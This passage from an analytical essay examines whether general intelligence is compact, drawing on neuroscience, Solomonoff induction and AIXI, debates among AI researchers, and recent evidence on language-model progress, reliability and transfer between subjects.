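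The argument does show that the genome cannot list the strength of every connection in an adult brain, because there are something like a hundred trillion strengths and 75 megabytes is too small to hold them. Most of that detail must come from learning, or from rules of growth that repeat across the brain. But at 50 characters a line, 75 megabytes is 1.5 million lines of computer code, enough for a great many special mechanisms. Yudkowsky himself guessed that the brain embodies about 1,000 deep mathematical insights into intelligence. A design that takes a thousand insights to understand may be smaller than Windows, but it is not compact in the sense that Byrnes needs.

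Even a small genome could build a different circuit in every area of the cortex. Marcus and colleagues point out that evolution often copies an existing mechanism and then modifies the copy. Growing cells also recognise one another by combinations of molecules on their surfaces. Twenty such molecules, each present or absent, could distinguish more than a million types of cell.

*Neuroscience basics for LessWrongians* gives examples of specialised wiring, such as cells that locate sounds by firing only when signals from both ears arrive at the same moment. The fibres leading to these cells differ in length, so each cell responds to sounds from a particular direction. But these circuits are in the brainstem, and Byrnes agrees that genes specify that part of the brain in detail. A better example for the cortex would be a circuit for planning or language that develops before any relevant experience.

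### Whether human brains are enlarged primate brains

Humans and chimpanzees last shared an ancestor six to eight million years ago, which is little time for a new kind of brain to evolve. Dean and colleagues quote the neuroscientist Robert Sapolsky, who says the biggest difference is that humans have three times as many neurons, because the cells that produce them divide a few more times before birth. Dean and colleagues add that humans do not seem to have any new cortical areas, and that other primates have counterparts of the main human language areas. If more of the same tissue explains why humans can do science and other apes can't, this would be the best natural evidence for the fourth premise, that enlarging the mechanism raises performance broadly.

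Wack rejects this account. He and Werbos argue that no lineage reached a higher level of intelligence by adding more of what it already had. Much of their case for humans depends on ion channels, the pores through which neurons pass electrical current. In nine of the ten mammal species studied, from a tiny shrew upwards, larger neurons have more channels in each patch of membrane, so a cubic millimetre of cortex can carry the same total current in all nine. Human neurons have far fewer channels than expected from this pattern. Wack suggests that this saves energy, and that humans use it for long-distance connections between brain areas.

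The ten species included macaques but no apes other than humans. Chimpanzees may have the same unusual neurons, in which case the neurons would not explain why only humans developed science. The link to long-distance connections is also a conjecture. Wack's figure for the number of neurons in the human cortex comes from a study whose title describes the human brain as "an isometrically scaled-up primate brain", meaning that it has about as many cells as expected for a primate brain of its size.

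Other steps in Wack's hierarchy are doubtful too. He says rodents learn only from their own experience while primates also learn by watching, but rats can learn some tasks by watching other rats. He places whales and dolphins, whose cortex lacks the fourth layer, at the top. Pilot whales have about 37 billion cortical neurons, roughly twice as many as humans. Wack says he is ranking architectures, not thinking ability, and that nobody has recorded what a whale's brain does during complex behaviour. Still, whales are a problem for the view that only the number of neurons matters, and so are crows, which plan and count without a layered cortex.

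Wack's claim about wiring is better supported. Larger brains need disproportionately more white matter, the bundles of long fibres that connect distant areas. Across 59 mammal species, brains with twice as much grey matter, which contains the cell bodies, have about 2.3 times as much white matter. Ventura-Antunes, Mota and Herculano-Houzel (2013), in *Different scaling of white matter volume, cortical connectivity, and gyrification*, found that white matter increases much faster as neurons are added in rodents than in primates, which connect a smaller fraction of their neurons over long distances. A rodent brain with as many neurons as a human brain would need far more wiring than a human brain does.

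Larger primate brains are also organised differently. *Scaling Principles of White Matter Connectivity*, which compares 14 primate species, reports that larger brains have sparser long-range connections and that signals take longer paths between areas. The change is gradual, so it is compatible with one learning algorithm running in every primate, but evolution did more than add columns to the same network. Engineers are not limited by the space inside a skull, but they face a similar problem when scaling up. A standard transformer compares every word with every other, so doubling the length of a text quadruples the number of comparisons.

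## Could a universal method for solving problems be simple?

Some computer scientists have looked for a compact mechanism in theory rather than in the brain, by asking what the best possible learning method would be. They found one that can learn any pattern a computer program can produce. The method has a very short definition, but no computer can run it.

### Predicting with every possible program

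Ray Solomonoff, one of the earliest AI researchers, published this method in 1964. It predicts the next bit in a sequence of 0s and 1s, which can encode any kind of data.

1. List every possible program for some chosen computer.
2. Give each program a weight of 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is its length in bits, so that each extra bit halves the weight.
3. Discard every program whose output conflicts with the sequence so far.
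4. Add up the weights of the remaining programs that print 0 next, and of those that print 1. Each bit's share of the total is its probability.

Suppose the sequence so far is 01010101 and only two programs remain. One is 10 bits long and prints alternating 0s and 1s forever. The other is 15 bits long and prints 01010101 followed by endless 1s. The shorter program has 2⁵ = 32 times the weight of the longer one, so the method gives a probability of 32/33, or 97%, that the next bit is 0.

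The weights are a mathematical version of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. Legg and Hutter (2007) point out in *Universal Intelligence* that intelligence tests reward the same preference. Almost everyone continues 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits and gives 58 as the next number.

Solomonoff's method learns quickly. Suppose a 1,000-bit program generates the sequence, and the method always predicts the more probable next bit. Each mistake eliminates at least half of the remaining weight. The total weight starts at no more than 1, and the true program's weight of 2^(−1000) is never eliminated, so the method makes at most 1,000 mistakes, however long the sequence is. According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), no other method makes fewer mistakes on average over all computable environments.

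The third step makes the method impossible to run. Some programs get stuck in a loop and never print another bit, and Alan Turing proved that no general procedure can identify all of them.

### From prediction to action

In 2000 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter extended Solomonoff's method to an agent that acts, which he called AIXI. In each cycle AIXI takes an action, and its environment returns an observation and a reward, which is a number. AIXI chooses its action in cycle k by this rule:

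aₖ = arg max(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] Σ(q) 2^(−ℓ(q))

Here a, o and r are actions, observations and rewards, and m is the last cycle that AIXI plans for. The final sum covers every program q that would respond to the actions a₁ to aₘ with exactly the observations and rewards o₁r₁ to oₘrₘ. Each q is a possible environment and ℓ(q) is its length in bits, so the sum is Solomonoff's weight for one possible course of events. AIXI multiplies this weight by the total reward still to come in that course of events. It then works backwards from cycle m, adding up the results for everything the environment might do (Σ) and assuming that AIXI will take the best action at each point (max). "Arg max" gives the best action rather than the reward it would bring.

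Working backwards lets AIXI accept a small loss now for a larger gain later. In Legg and Hutter's example of a playground slide, an agent gets a small reward for resting at the bottom, nothing for climbing, and a large reward for sliding down. If it looks only one step ahead, it will never deliberately climb.

Like Solomonoff's method, AIXI is impossible to run. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003), Hutter describes a version that considers only programs up to l bits long and runs each for at most t steps. This version can run, but its computing time grows as t × 2^l. For programs of 1,000 bits, about as long as two lines of text, that is more than 10³⁰⁰ steps. A much rougher approximation works on real computers. In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), Hutter reports that it learned noughts and crosses, Pac-Man and a simple form of poker by trial and error,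 without being given the rules.

### A formula for universal intelligence

Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, worked with Hutter to turn the same ideas into a measure of intelligence:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Υ(π) is the universal intelligence of an agent π. The sum covers every environment μ in E, the set of all environments that a program can describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in μ. K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. An environment with a complexity of 10 bits has a weight of about a thousandth, and one with 30 bits has a weight of about a billionth.

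Deep Blue scores very low on Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence because chess is only one environment, and a fairly complex one. A crude program that records which action earned the most reward after each observation scores higher, since it can exploit simple patterns in almost any environment. AIXI has the highest possible score, but this is not independent evidence of its intelligence, because the measure is based on AIXI's equations. The measure doesn't account for how much computation an agent uses, so an agent could score very highly without the efficiency that Yudkowsky's definition requires.

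A more serious problem is that a program's length depends on the programming language. Legg and Hutter reply that switching languages adds at most the length of a translator, a program that lets one computer run another's code. But a translator of only 100 bits can change an environment's weight by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰. Hibbard (2008) showed that the measure is biased unless one restricts the choice of computer. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) adds that with a bad choice, AIXI may never learn to act well. Some researchers reject the preference for simplicity altogether, as in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). AIXI is therefore simple to define, but its performance depends on a choice of language that the definition leaves open.

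### Legg's limit on simple predictors

No computer can run Solomonoff's method, and Legg proved in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006) that no computable method is nearly as powerful and nearly as short. He counts a predictor as learning a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. Under that definition, any computable predictor that can learn every sequence of complexity up to n must itself have a complexity of at least about n, even with unlimited time, memory and data.

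To prove it, Legg takes any predictor and constructs a sequence that defeats it. Each bit is the opposite of what the predictor predicts after seeing the earlier bits, so the predictor gets every bit wrong. A short program can generate this sequence by running the predictor and reversing its answers, so the sequence is at most slightly more complex than the predictor. If the predictor can learn every sequence of complexity up to n, the sequence that defeats it must be more complex than n, so the predictor's own complexity must be nearly n or more.

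Legg also shows that a predictor only slightly more complex than this would be enough. It runs every program of up to n bits and predicts using one whose output matches the sequence so far. To avoid waiting for programs that get stuck, it needs the number of programs that never get stuck. For n = 1,000, this number takes about 1,020 bits to write down, and the rest of the predictor is a short routine that is the same for every n. So a powerful predictor is complex because it contains one number that is extremely hard to find, not because it needs a large collection of skills.

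The theorem matters little for the sequences a machine in our world is likely to meet. Legg proves that one simple predictor can learn every sequence whose nth bit, from some point onwards, takes fewer than 2ⁿ steps to compute. For the 300th bit, that allows about 10⁹⁰ steps, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. No physical process could keep producing a sequence that exceeds this limit.

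This simple predictor is too slow to use. After 100 bits, it has to run about 2¹⁰¹ programs for 2¹⁰¹ steps each, or roughly 10⁶¹ steps in total. Legg's argument applies again if we require a fast predictor. A predictor that takes one second per bit will fail on some sequence that takes barely more than a second per bit to produce. A rival with a copy of the predictor could win every round of a guessing game by generating such a sequence, but most natural processes are not designed to defeat a predictor.

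Legg also proves that, beyond a complexity of perhaps 1,000 bits, nobody can prove that any particular predictor learns every sequence up to that level. He concludes that very general predictors must be developed mainly by experiment. This conflicts with Kelly's hope for a theory that could judge AI designs in advance, though a theory could still be useful without covering every sequence.

### No free lunch

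A different argument against general methods comes from the no-free-lunch theorems, which show that all learning methods perform equally well when averaged over all possible problems. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) explains that people often use these theorems to argue that researchers should concentrate on specific domains.

Suppose a computer shows us four bits, one at a time, and we have to predict the second, third and fourth. One method always predicts a change from the last bit, and another always predicts a repeat. On 0101, the first method gets all three predictions right and the second gets none. On 0000, the second gets all three right and the first gets none. Across all 16 possible sequences, each method gets 24 of its 48 predictions right. So does any other method, because whatever bits we have seen, half of the sequences that begin that way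 continue with 0 and half with 1.

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) shows that if every possible history is equally likely, a method's past success is no guide to its future success. The paper imagines a huge population of creatures, each born with random answers to every possible question. Each day there is one new question, and every creature that gets it wrong dies. After three days the survivors have perfect records, but they are no more likely to get the fourth question right than if they guessed. Evolution therefore cannot produce useful expectations from nothing. Ebtekar and colleagues suggest that evolution had a head start because molecules form simple circuits more often than complicated ones.

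The usual reply is that the real world is structured. An average over all possible sequences is almost entirely an average over noise, since fewer than one long sequence in 500 has a description even ten bits shorter than itself. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, argue that a learner has to assume that its environment has some structure, but need not assume what kind. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) similarly concludes that a preference for simplicity is enough to learn from data that are simple. This preference is still an assumption, and no amount of data alone can justify it.

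A universal learner can also do much worse than a specialist who already knows the subject. Ebtekar and colleagues therefore give Solomonoff's programs access to all existing information, so that a program that uses the text of *Hamlet* needs to contain only the text's location. They prove that a rival can then do better only to the extent that its code contains extra information about the data. This resembles the second premise's combination of a short method and a separate store of knowledge, but the proof applies only to an ideal learner that no computer can run.

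### General without being universal

A universal method can learn anything computable, while a general one might only need to handle a wide range of problems in a structured world. Hernández-Orallo (2018), in *I.G.*, makes this distinction more precise by calling a system general if it solves all tasks up to some level of difficulty, which can mean the effort needed to find a solution. Unlike a universal system, such a system can exist with limited resources.

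In *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (2022), an exchange published by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, the psychologist Steven Pinker defines intelligence as using information to attain a goal in an environment. Since no physical system can know every law of its world in detail, he concludes that there are "as many intelligences as there are goals and environments", and that there will be no "wonder algorithm", just better and better gadgets.

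Pinker's premise rules out a universal intelligence, but not a general one. A single system can pursue many goals if something specifies the goal, as the reward does in Legg and Hutter's framework. It also doesn't need to know everything about its environment in advance if it can learn. Pinker could still be right that the best driver and the best babysitter will be different machines, but that is a prediction about engineering and doesn't follow from his definition.

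Aaronson admitted that he had no definition of general intelligence, but said that most people would call a simulation of Albert Einstein's brain superintelligent if it ran a thousand times faster than the original. Pinker replied that Einstein was much less impressive on quantum physics and world government than on relativity. He added that the number of possible theories grows exponentially with their complexity, so searching them a thousand times faster would hardly help. Aaronson answered that the simulation would have Einstein's talent for finding shortcuts through that search even before anyone sped it up.

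Aaronson is right about the shortcuts, but his example supports only the claim that a machine could be as general as a person and much faster. A neuron-by-neuron copy of a brain might contain no compact mechanism.

In Aaronson's *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, Pinker compared superintelligence to Superman's powers. He argued that we can build machines that fly and machines that see X-rays, but they rely on different technologies, and no single physiology called "superpower" explains them all. Aaronson imagined a nineteenth-century sceptic making the same objection to the computer, asking why one device should play music, send messages and do difficult calculations.

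This is a good reply, because computers do combine unrelated abilities in one fairly simple design. However, a computer plays music and does calculations by running different programs, and people had to write each one. The analogy would support a wonder algorithm only if the machine could write those programs itself.

### LeCun and Hassabis

The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* describes a similar dispute in December 2025 between Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was then leaving Meta, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. LeCun said there is no such thing as general intelligence and humans only think they are general. He said "we suck" at chess, for example, because we have too little memory to search many possible moves.

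Hassabis replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some extent, but argued that brains and large AI models are approximately Turing machines, which could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. As for chess, he found it amazing that brains evolved for hunting and gathering could invent the game at all.

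LeCun and colleagues responded at greater length in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They argue that people, with limited memory and time, can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems and don't notice the rest. They add that a system that divides finite energy among infinitely many tasks can give almost none to each, so specialists will outperform it. Instead of generality, they would aim for adaptability, measured by how quickly a system learns new tasks and how wide a range it can learn.

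Hassabis is right to separate general from universal, but his test is too easy to pass. With unlimited time and memory, a home computer from the 1980s could run any program, yet nobody would call it generally intelligent. Being able to run a program is also different from being able to discover it.

The sliver argument has the opposite fault, because it sets a standard that no finite system could meet. A rule that gives a yes-or-no answer from 20 yes-or-no facts has to cover about a million combinations of facts. A typical rule of this kind has no pattern, so anyone learning it would have to memorise about a million answers. The rules that people need in practice, such as when to call a doctor, are usually much simpler. Chess is better evidence of human limits, because it has structure that machines can exploit and people can't.

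The argument from energy works only if the tasks have nothing in common. If learning arithmetic helps with accounting, surveying and chemistry, the energy spent on arithmetic serves all three. Goldfeder and colleagues seem to accept that tasks overlap, since they recommend that AI systems acquire generic knowledge and use models of the world to take on new tasks. Their disagreement with Hassabis is therefore narrower than it sounds. Both sides deny that any finite system can be good at everything and think humans can learn a great many things.

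### Short programs that contain many methods

A general method with a short definition may still work by combining many narrow ones. *Is General Intelligence "Compact"?*, an essay posted on an online forum, distinguishes two possibilities. General intelligence could be a single method that works efficiently on all the problems that matter in the real world, or it could be an ensemble, a system that selects or generates narrow methods and combines their results.

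AIXI is an ensemble in this sense, although its definition takes up one line. *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) expresses Solomonoff's method as a weighted average of roughly every prediction rule that a program can approximate. One rule might predict tides and another card games, and the definition only specifies how to weight them. The version of AIXI that can run on a computer also searches through a huge number of separate programs. AIXI therefore meets half of the definition of "compact" used so far, because its description is short but it runs a collection of special-purpose methods.

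The essay argues that humans are ensembles too. People with prosopagnosia cannot recognise faces but can usually still tell other objects apart, while people with a much rarer disorder can recognise faces but have trouble with other objects. Face recognition also becomes narrower with experience. At six months, babies can distinguish monkey faces about as well as human ones, but by nine months they are better with human faces. These cases show that the brain ends up with specialised skills, but a single learning process could have produced those skills.

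The essay also argues that the more structure the world has, the more likely one simple method can exploit it. A commenter objects that structure does not always favour a single method. On a flat plain with a hundred tall, narrow peaks, anyone who knows where the peaks are can do very well, but they have to learn each location separately.

The commenter also thinks the essay needs three categories instead of two. A simple system uses the same process for every task. A specialised ensemble has a fixed set of narrow methods and can do little else. A universally adaptable system falls between them and generates new narrow methods as it needs them. The commenter places humans somewhere between the specialised and adaptable kinds. The essay's author replies that they meant the adaptable kind when they wrote about an ensemble.

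Engineers would still have reason to isolate the process that generates the adaptable system's narrow methods. But the author expects that improving this process would mainly help a system learn new subjects faster. A system that had already learned chess and chemistry would not immediately get better at either.

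## Has AI advanced through general methods or through accumulated knowledge?

In the 1950s, AI researchers first tried to write down a general method for solving problems. Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon began work on a program called the General Problem Solver in 1957. They deliberately built in the separation that the second premise describes, keeping the method in one part and the facts about each problem in another, so that one method could handle logic exercises, puzzles and integrals.

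### The General Problem Solver

The program's method was means-ends analysis.

1. Compare the present situation with the goal and pick out the most important difference.
2. Choose an action that reduces this kind of difference.
3. Take the action if it is possible. If something prevents it, make removing the obstacle a new goal and go back to step 1.

The program could solve the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, for example. In a version with three discs, the small, medium and large discs start in a pile on peg A. The player has to rebuild the pile on peg C, moving one disc at a time and never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The most important difference is that the large disc is on A and should be on C. It can't move while the medium disc is on top of it, so the new goal is to move the medium disc to B. The small disc prevents that, so the program moves the small disc to C and the medium disc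 to B. The small disc now blocks peg C, so the program moves it to B, on top of the medium disc, and then moves the large disc to C. The other two discs follow in the same way, and the solution takes seven moves, the fewest possible.

The program started with the large disc only because people had ranked larger discs as more important. If they had ranked the small disc first, the program would have moved it to C immediately, and nothing would have made it move the disc again, but the solution involves moving it four times. People had to supply a ranking like this for every new kind of problem, along with a list of actions and the differences each one reduces. By 1969, George Ernst and Newell had done this for eleven kinds of problem, all small and completely specified.

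Without such help, the method has to search blindly, and as Pinker told Aaronson, extra speed does little to improve a blind search. With ten possible actions at every step, a computer a thousand times faster can look only three steps further ahead in the same time.

### Feigenbaum, Lenat and the knowledge principle

Edward Feigenbaum, a former student of Simon's, drew the opposite lesson from DENDRAL, a program he and colleagues at Stanford began in 1965. DENDRAL worked out the structure of molecules from measurements of their fragments. It used an ordinary search method, but chemists' rules about how molecules break apart let it rule out most candidate structures, and the team improved its results by adding more chemical knowledge.

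Douglas Lenat came to a similar view after writing Eurisko, a program meant to discover new concepts and better ways of discovering them. It won a war-game tournament by designing strange but effective fleets, but then it stopped producing good ideas. Lenat concluded that programs learn slowly mainly because they have so little knowledge. He and Feigenbaum argued that a program performs well chiefly because of the specific knowledge it can use, a position they called the knowledge principle.

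In 1984 Lenat started Cyc, a project to write down common sense by hand in statements like "a person can't be in two places at once." He hoped Cyc would eventually know enough to read and learn by itself. By 2017 it contained about 25 million statements and had taken more than a thousand person-years of work. It had some commercial uses but never became the fast learner Lenat wanted.

### Sutton's bitter lesson

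Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (in which a system learns by trial, error and reward), argued in his short 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* that researchers repeatedly build their own understanding of a subject into their programs, which helps for a while and then holds them back. He wrote that search and learning, general methods that can use ever more computing power, overtake such programs. Deep Blue beat Kasparov mainly by searching enormous numbers of positions, which disappointed researchers who had tried to program an understanding of chess. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words and the human vocal tract.

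Sutton thought the contents of minds were "tremendously, irredeemably complex", and he wanted researchers to build only the methods that can discover those contents, not the contents themselves. His essay is sometimes read as support for a simple core of intelligence, but he was defending a compact procedure that produces a complex result.

Sutton's examples also come from subjects with plenty of recorded data or exact rules. AlphaZero could learn Go from self-play alone because a program can always determine who won. Nobody has a comparable simulator for medicine or contract law, so language models learn those subjects from what people have written, which is accumulated knowledge. For this reason, Sutton said in a 2025 interview that he doubted language models are a clear case of the bitter lesson.

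### The Hanson and Yudkowsky debate

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued over the same question from 2008, in blog posts and later in person, and MIRI collected the exchange in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Their main subject was whether one AI system might improve itself fast enough to leave everyone else behind within weeks or even hours. Yudkowsky thought this likely. He expected progress to come from deep insights into how minds work, each of which would help with almost every task, and he guessed that the brain embodies about a thousand such insights. Hanson expected progress to come from many separate improvements and a great deal of content.

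Hanson's best example was Douglas Engelbart, who understood in 1962 that computers could help people build better tools, including better computers. By 1968 his team had a working mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. If a few key insights were enough, the team should have advanced much faster than everyone else. Instead it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson thought that even if Engelbart had visited the future and seen modern software, it would have made little difference, because tools also need "thousands of small insights" from the people who build and use them.

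Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools did not make people much better at building further tools. A better mouse makes a programmer slightly faster, whereas a better AI system might be better at designing AI systems. This distinction is fair, but it concerns how fast improvements come once they start, not whether they will consist of a few fundamental advances or many minor ones.

### How the two predictions turned out

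Yudkowsky was right that one method could work almost everywhere. No one wrote separate programs for French grammar, organic chemistry and tax law. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, accepts that developers use a variety of techniques, but says these are mostly ways of harnessing one much simpler process, which is training a network to predict a very large body of data. (Jakub Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist.)

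But Yudkowsky had dismissed large, simple neural networks and thought the right program would need little hardware. A fairly simple program worked, using enormous amounts of hardware and text. The research group MIT FutureTech argues in *How Much Would It Have Cost Claude Shannon to Train Claude Opus?* that many of AI's basic ideas date from the 1950s and 1960s but weren't practical until there was enough computing power.

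Hanson was right that content matters. Without the trillions of words that people wrote, the same training method produces nothing of interest. But he was wrong to admire Cyc, because language models learned far more common sense from ordinary text than Lenat's staff ever typed in. In 2011 Hanson acknowledged that Lenat might have sought the wrong content or format.

He also expected the builders of AI systems to trade content with one another, which has happened only in part. Engineers can sometimes combine two networks by averaging their parameters, but usually only if both began as copies of the same network. They can also train one model on another's answers. But they still have no simple way to take what one model has learned about chemistry and insert it into an unrelated model.

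The record is mixed on whether AI has advanced through a few deep insights or many small ones. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* says that replacing an older design, the LSTM, with the transformer in 2017 and 2018 made a huge difference, and that the transformer's advantage grows with network size. That looks like one of Yudkowsky's deep insights. But Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has described GPT-4 as better than GPT-3 in hundreds of little ways, which fits Hanson's view. Krakauer's argument that AI systems grow more complicated as they improve also favours Hanson, so far as it holds.

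### Algorithms and computing power

More recent evidence seems at first to favour insight over added computing power. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the growth in models' abilities in recent years has come mainly from algorithmic progress, meaning changes that get the same performance from less computing power. Most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models took fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, including some that were the best in the world when they came out. One guess from outside Anthropic, in *My picture of the present in AI*, is that algorithms account for perhaps 60% or 80% of progress.

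Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Researchers need computers to find out which ideas work, and many ideas work only on a large scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers. A "mixture of experts" network, which uses only some of its parameters for each word, might be 1.1 times as efficient as an ordinary one in a training run of 10²⁰ operations and 4 times as efficient at 10²⁵. If a developer adopts this design and also moves from the small run to the large one, the design contributes a factor of 1.1 if we count it before the increase in scale and a factor of 4 if we count it after. Both are valid, so any exact division of credit between the design and the added computing power is partly arbitrary.

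Algorithmic progress is also not the same as insight into general intelligence, because it can include choosing better training text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, expects some future gains to come from dull work such as deciding how much computer code to put in the training mix. If a model improves because it is trained on more useful text, that supports Feigenbaum's view, even if the gain is counted as algorithmic progress.

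### Better prediction and better performance

The two main stages of training a language model have improved at different times. The first is pretraining on text, and it is scored by the pretraining loss, which is lower when the model gives the actual next word a higher probability. In Raschka's example, "I really like chocolate", a model that has seen the first three words and gives "chocolate" a probability of 50% has a loss on that word of −ln 0.5 = 0.69. At 90%, the loss is 0.11. The pretraining loss is the average of these losses over a large body of text. In the later stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers.

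In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of thirteen of its models, measured on its own code. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, although GPT-5.2 was much better. He concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from the later stage of training and from models that reason at length before answering. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), three successive Claude Sonnet models also had nearly identical losses, but they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of ability.

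Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. Radar Digital reports no matching acceleration in measures of ability, but the two kinds of measure may not be comparable. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no scale of AI ability has equal steps as a thermometer does, so nobody can say whether a rise from 133 to 140 is a bigger improvement than a rise from 130 to 133.

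Reinforcement learning on reasoning problems is probably the best recent candidate for a single idea with wide effects. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) finds that progress sped up on three of four measures and attributes this to reasoning models. The blogger nostalgebraist notes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in 2024 and Anthropic's did in late 2025, and suspects that both companies made the same change at different times. Others attribute Anthropic's speed-up to AI systems that help write the company's code.

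But the companies apply this idea to particular tasks rather than to reasoning in the abstract. Anthropic's models practise in thousands of separate environments, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's essay. Someone has to build or generate each environment and check that its rewards make sense. Either side of the 2008 debate could have cited this combination of one method and thousands of things to practise as support.

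### Broad gains in paid work

Whatever the cause, the gains extend well beyond exam questions. Mazeika and colleagues introduced the *Remote Labor Index* in October 2025. It gives AI agents real freelance projects, such as video games, animations and architectural drawings, and measures how often people judge the result at least as good as a professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% in November 2026, while Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%.

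A sixteenfold rise in thirteen months, across trades with little in common, is strong evidence that developers can raise performance broadly. It is hard to reconcile with Byrnes's forecast that language models will never be more than aids. It is weaker evidence about which abilities improved. Making an animation and drawing a house plan require different knowledge, but both require an agent to follow a client's brief, operate unfamiliar software, and open the finished file to check that it works. An agent that got much better at these shared tasks would improve at every project on the list, even if it got no better at design.

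### Reliability on easy questions

AI models look less capable on a test of much simpler abilities. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) presents 544 easy questions, such as how many mugs in a photograph have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The researchers kept a family only if at least three of four people had solved its original question, and used only questions that some earlier model had answered incorrectly at least once.

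The five best models gave the right answer on a single try 96% to 98% of the time. Kelly and colleagues then asked how often a model would get a whole family right, with four tries at each of the four variants. On this measure the same five models averaged 85.8%, and the weakest of the eighteen models fell to 18.6%.

When a model made mistakes on a family of four variants of the same question, it usually failed only one variant. Among the twelve best models, between 61% and 85% of the families with any mistake had mistakes on a single variant, and the model got the other three right every time. In one family about spatial relationships, fifteen of the eighteen models made mistakes on the same variant. A model that had no idea how to count partly hidden objects, for example, should fail all four variants of a question about them. These models seem to have the ability in question but to apply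 it unevenly, depending on details that a person would ignore.

This does not show that the models lack general intelligence. People make careless mistakes too, and individual human testers answered only 91% of the original questions correctly, fewer than the best models. Kelly and colleagues didn't ask anyone the same question repeatedly, so there is no human figure for consistency. Also, 73% of the models' wrong answers came from misreading an image, which even a brilliant mathematician with poor eyesight might do.

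The study also comes close to testing the fourth premise directly. Developers let users choose how long a model reasons before it answers. Raising this setting adds reasoning without changing the model's parameters or the knowledge stored in them. When Kelly and colleagues raised it from low to high on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, the model's reliability rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision questions. Across models, too, extra reasoning helped much more with text and symbols than with images. So more reasoning greatly improves performance only where a lack of reasoning was limiting it.

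### Whether practice in one subject improves others

If the same mechanism does the reasoning in every subject, a model trained on mathematics should also get better at other subjects. People have long made the same claim about schoolchildren. *Does Learning Mathematical Problem-Solving Generalize to Broader Reasoning?* (2025) cites research on humans to support it, but the training studies described by van der Maas and colleagues mostly found weak benefits, limited to abilities close to the trained one.

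Researchers can test whether ability in one subject carries over to others by training AI models in that subject and measuring their performance in the rest. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) tested a range of models that were already good at mathematics. Its Transferability Index is positive if progress in mathematics came with progress elsewhere and negative if other abilities got worse. Some models had positive scores and others negative. Researchers have since taken this as evidence that gains from reinforcement learning carry over better than gains from training on worked examples, in which a model learns to imitate solutions.

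Even with reinforcement learning, gains in one subject do not reliably extend to others. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared two models, Alibaba's Qwen3 and Google's Gemma 3, after identical mathematics training. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse. Adding programming to Qwen3's training improved its programming but did not make it better at everything. If mathematics training strengthened a general mechanism that both models shared, it should not have helped one and harmed the other on the same tasks.

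Transfer can also run one way. In *ROSS* (2026), a model that practised mathematics improved on every programming and instruction-following test in the study. The model that practised programming gained between 1.6 and 2.7 points on two mathematics competitions and lost 1.8 on a third. These changes are small, and some may be due to chance.

Reasoning can develop as a narrow skill. *Post-training is (Massive) Supervised Learning* (2026) trained some models on worked mathematics or programming problems without first teaching them ordinary language. The mathematics model still wrote coherent arguments about competition problems, but every model trained on one subject failed at the other. Coherent reasoning in one subject is therefore poor evidence of a mechanism that would work in another.

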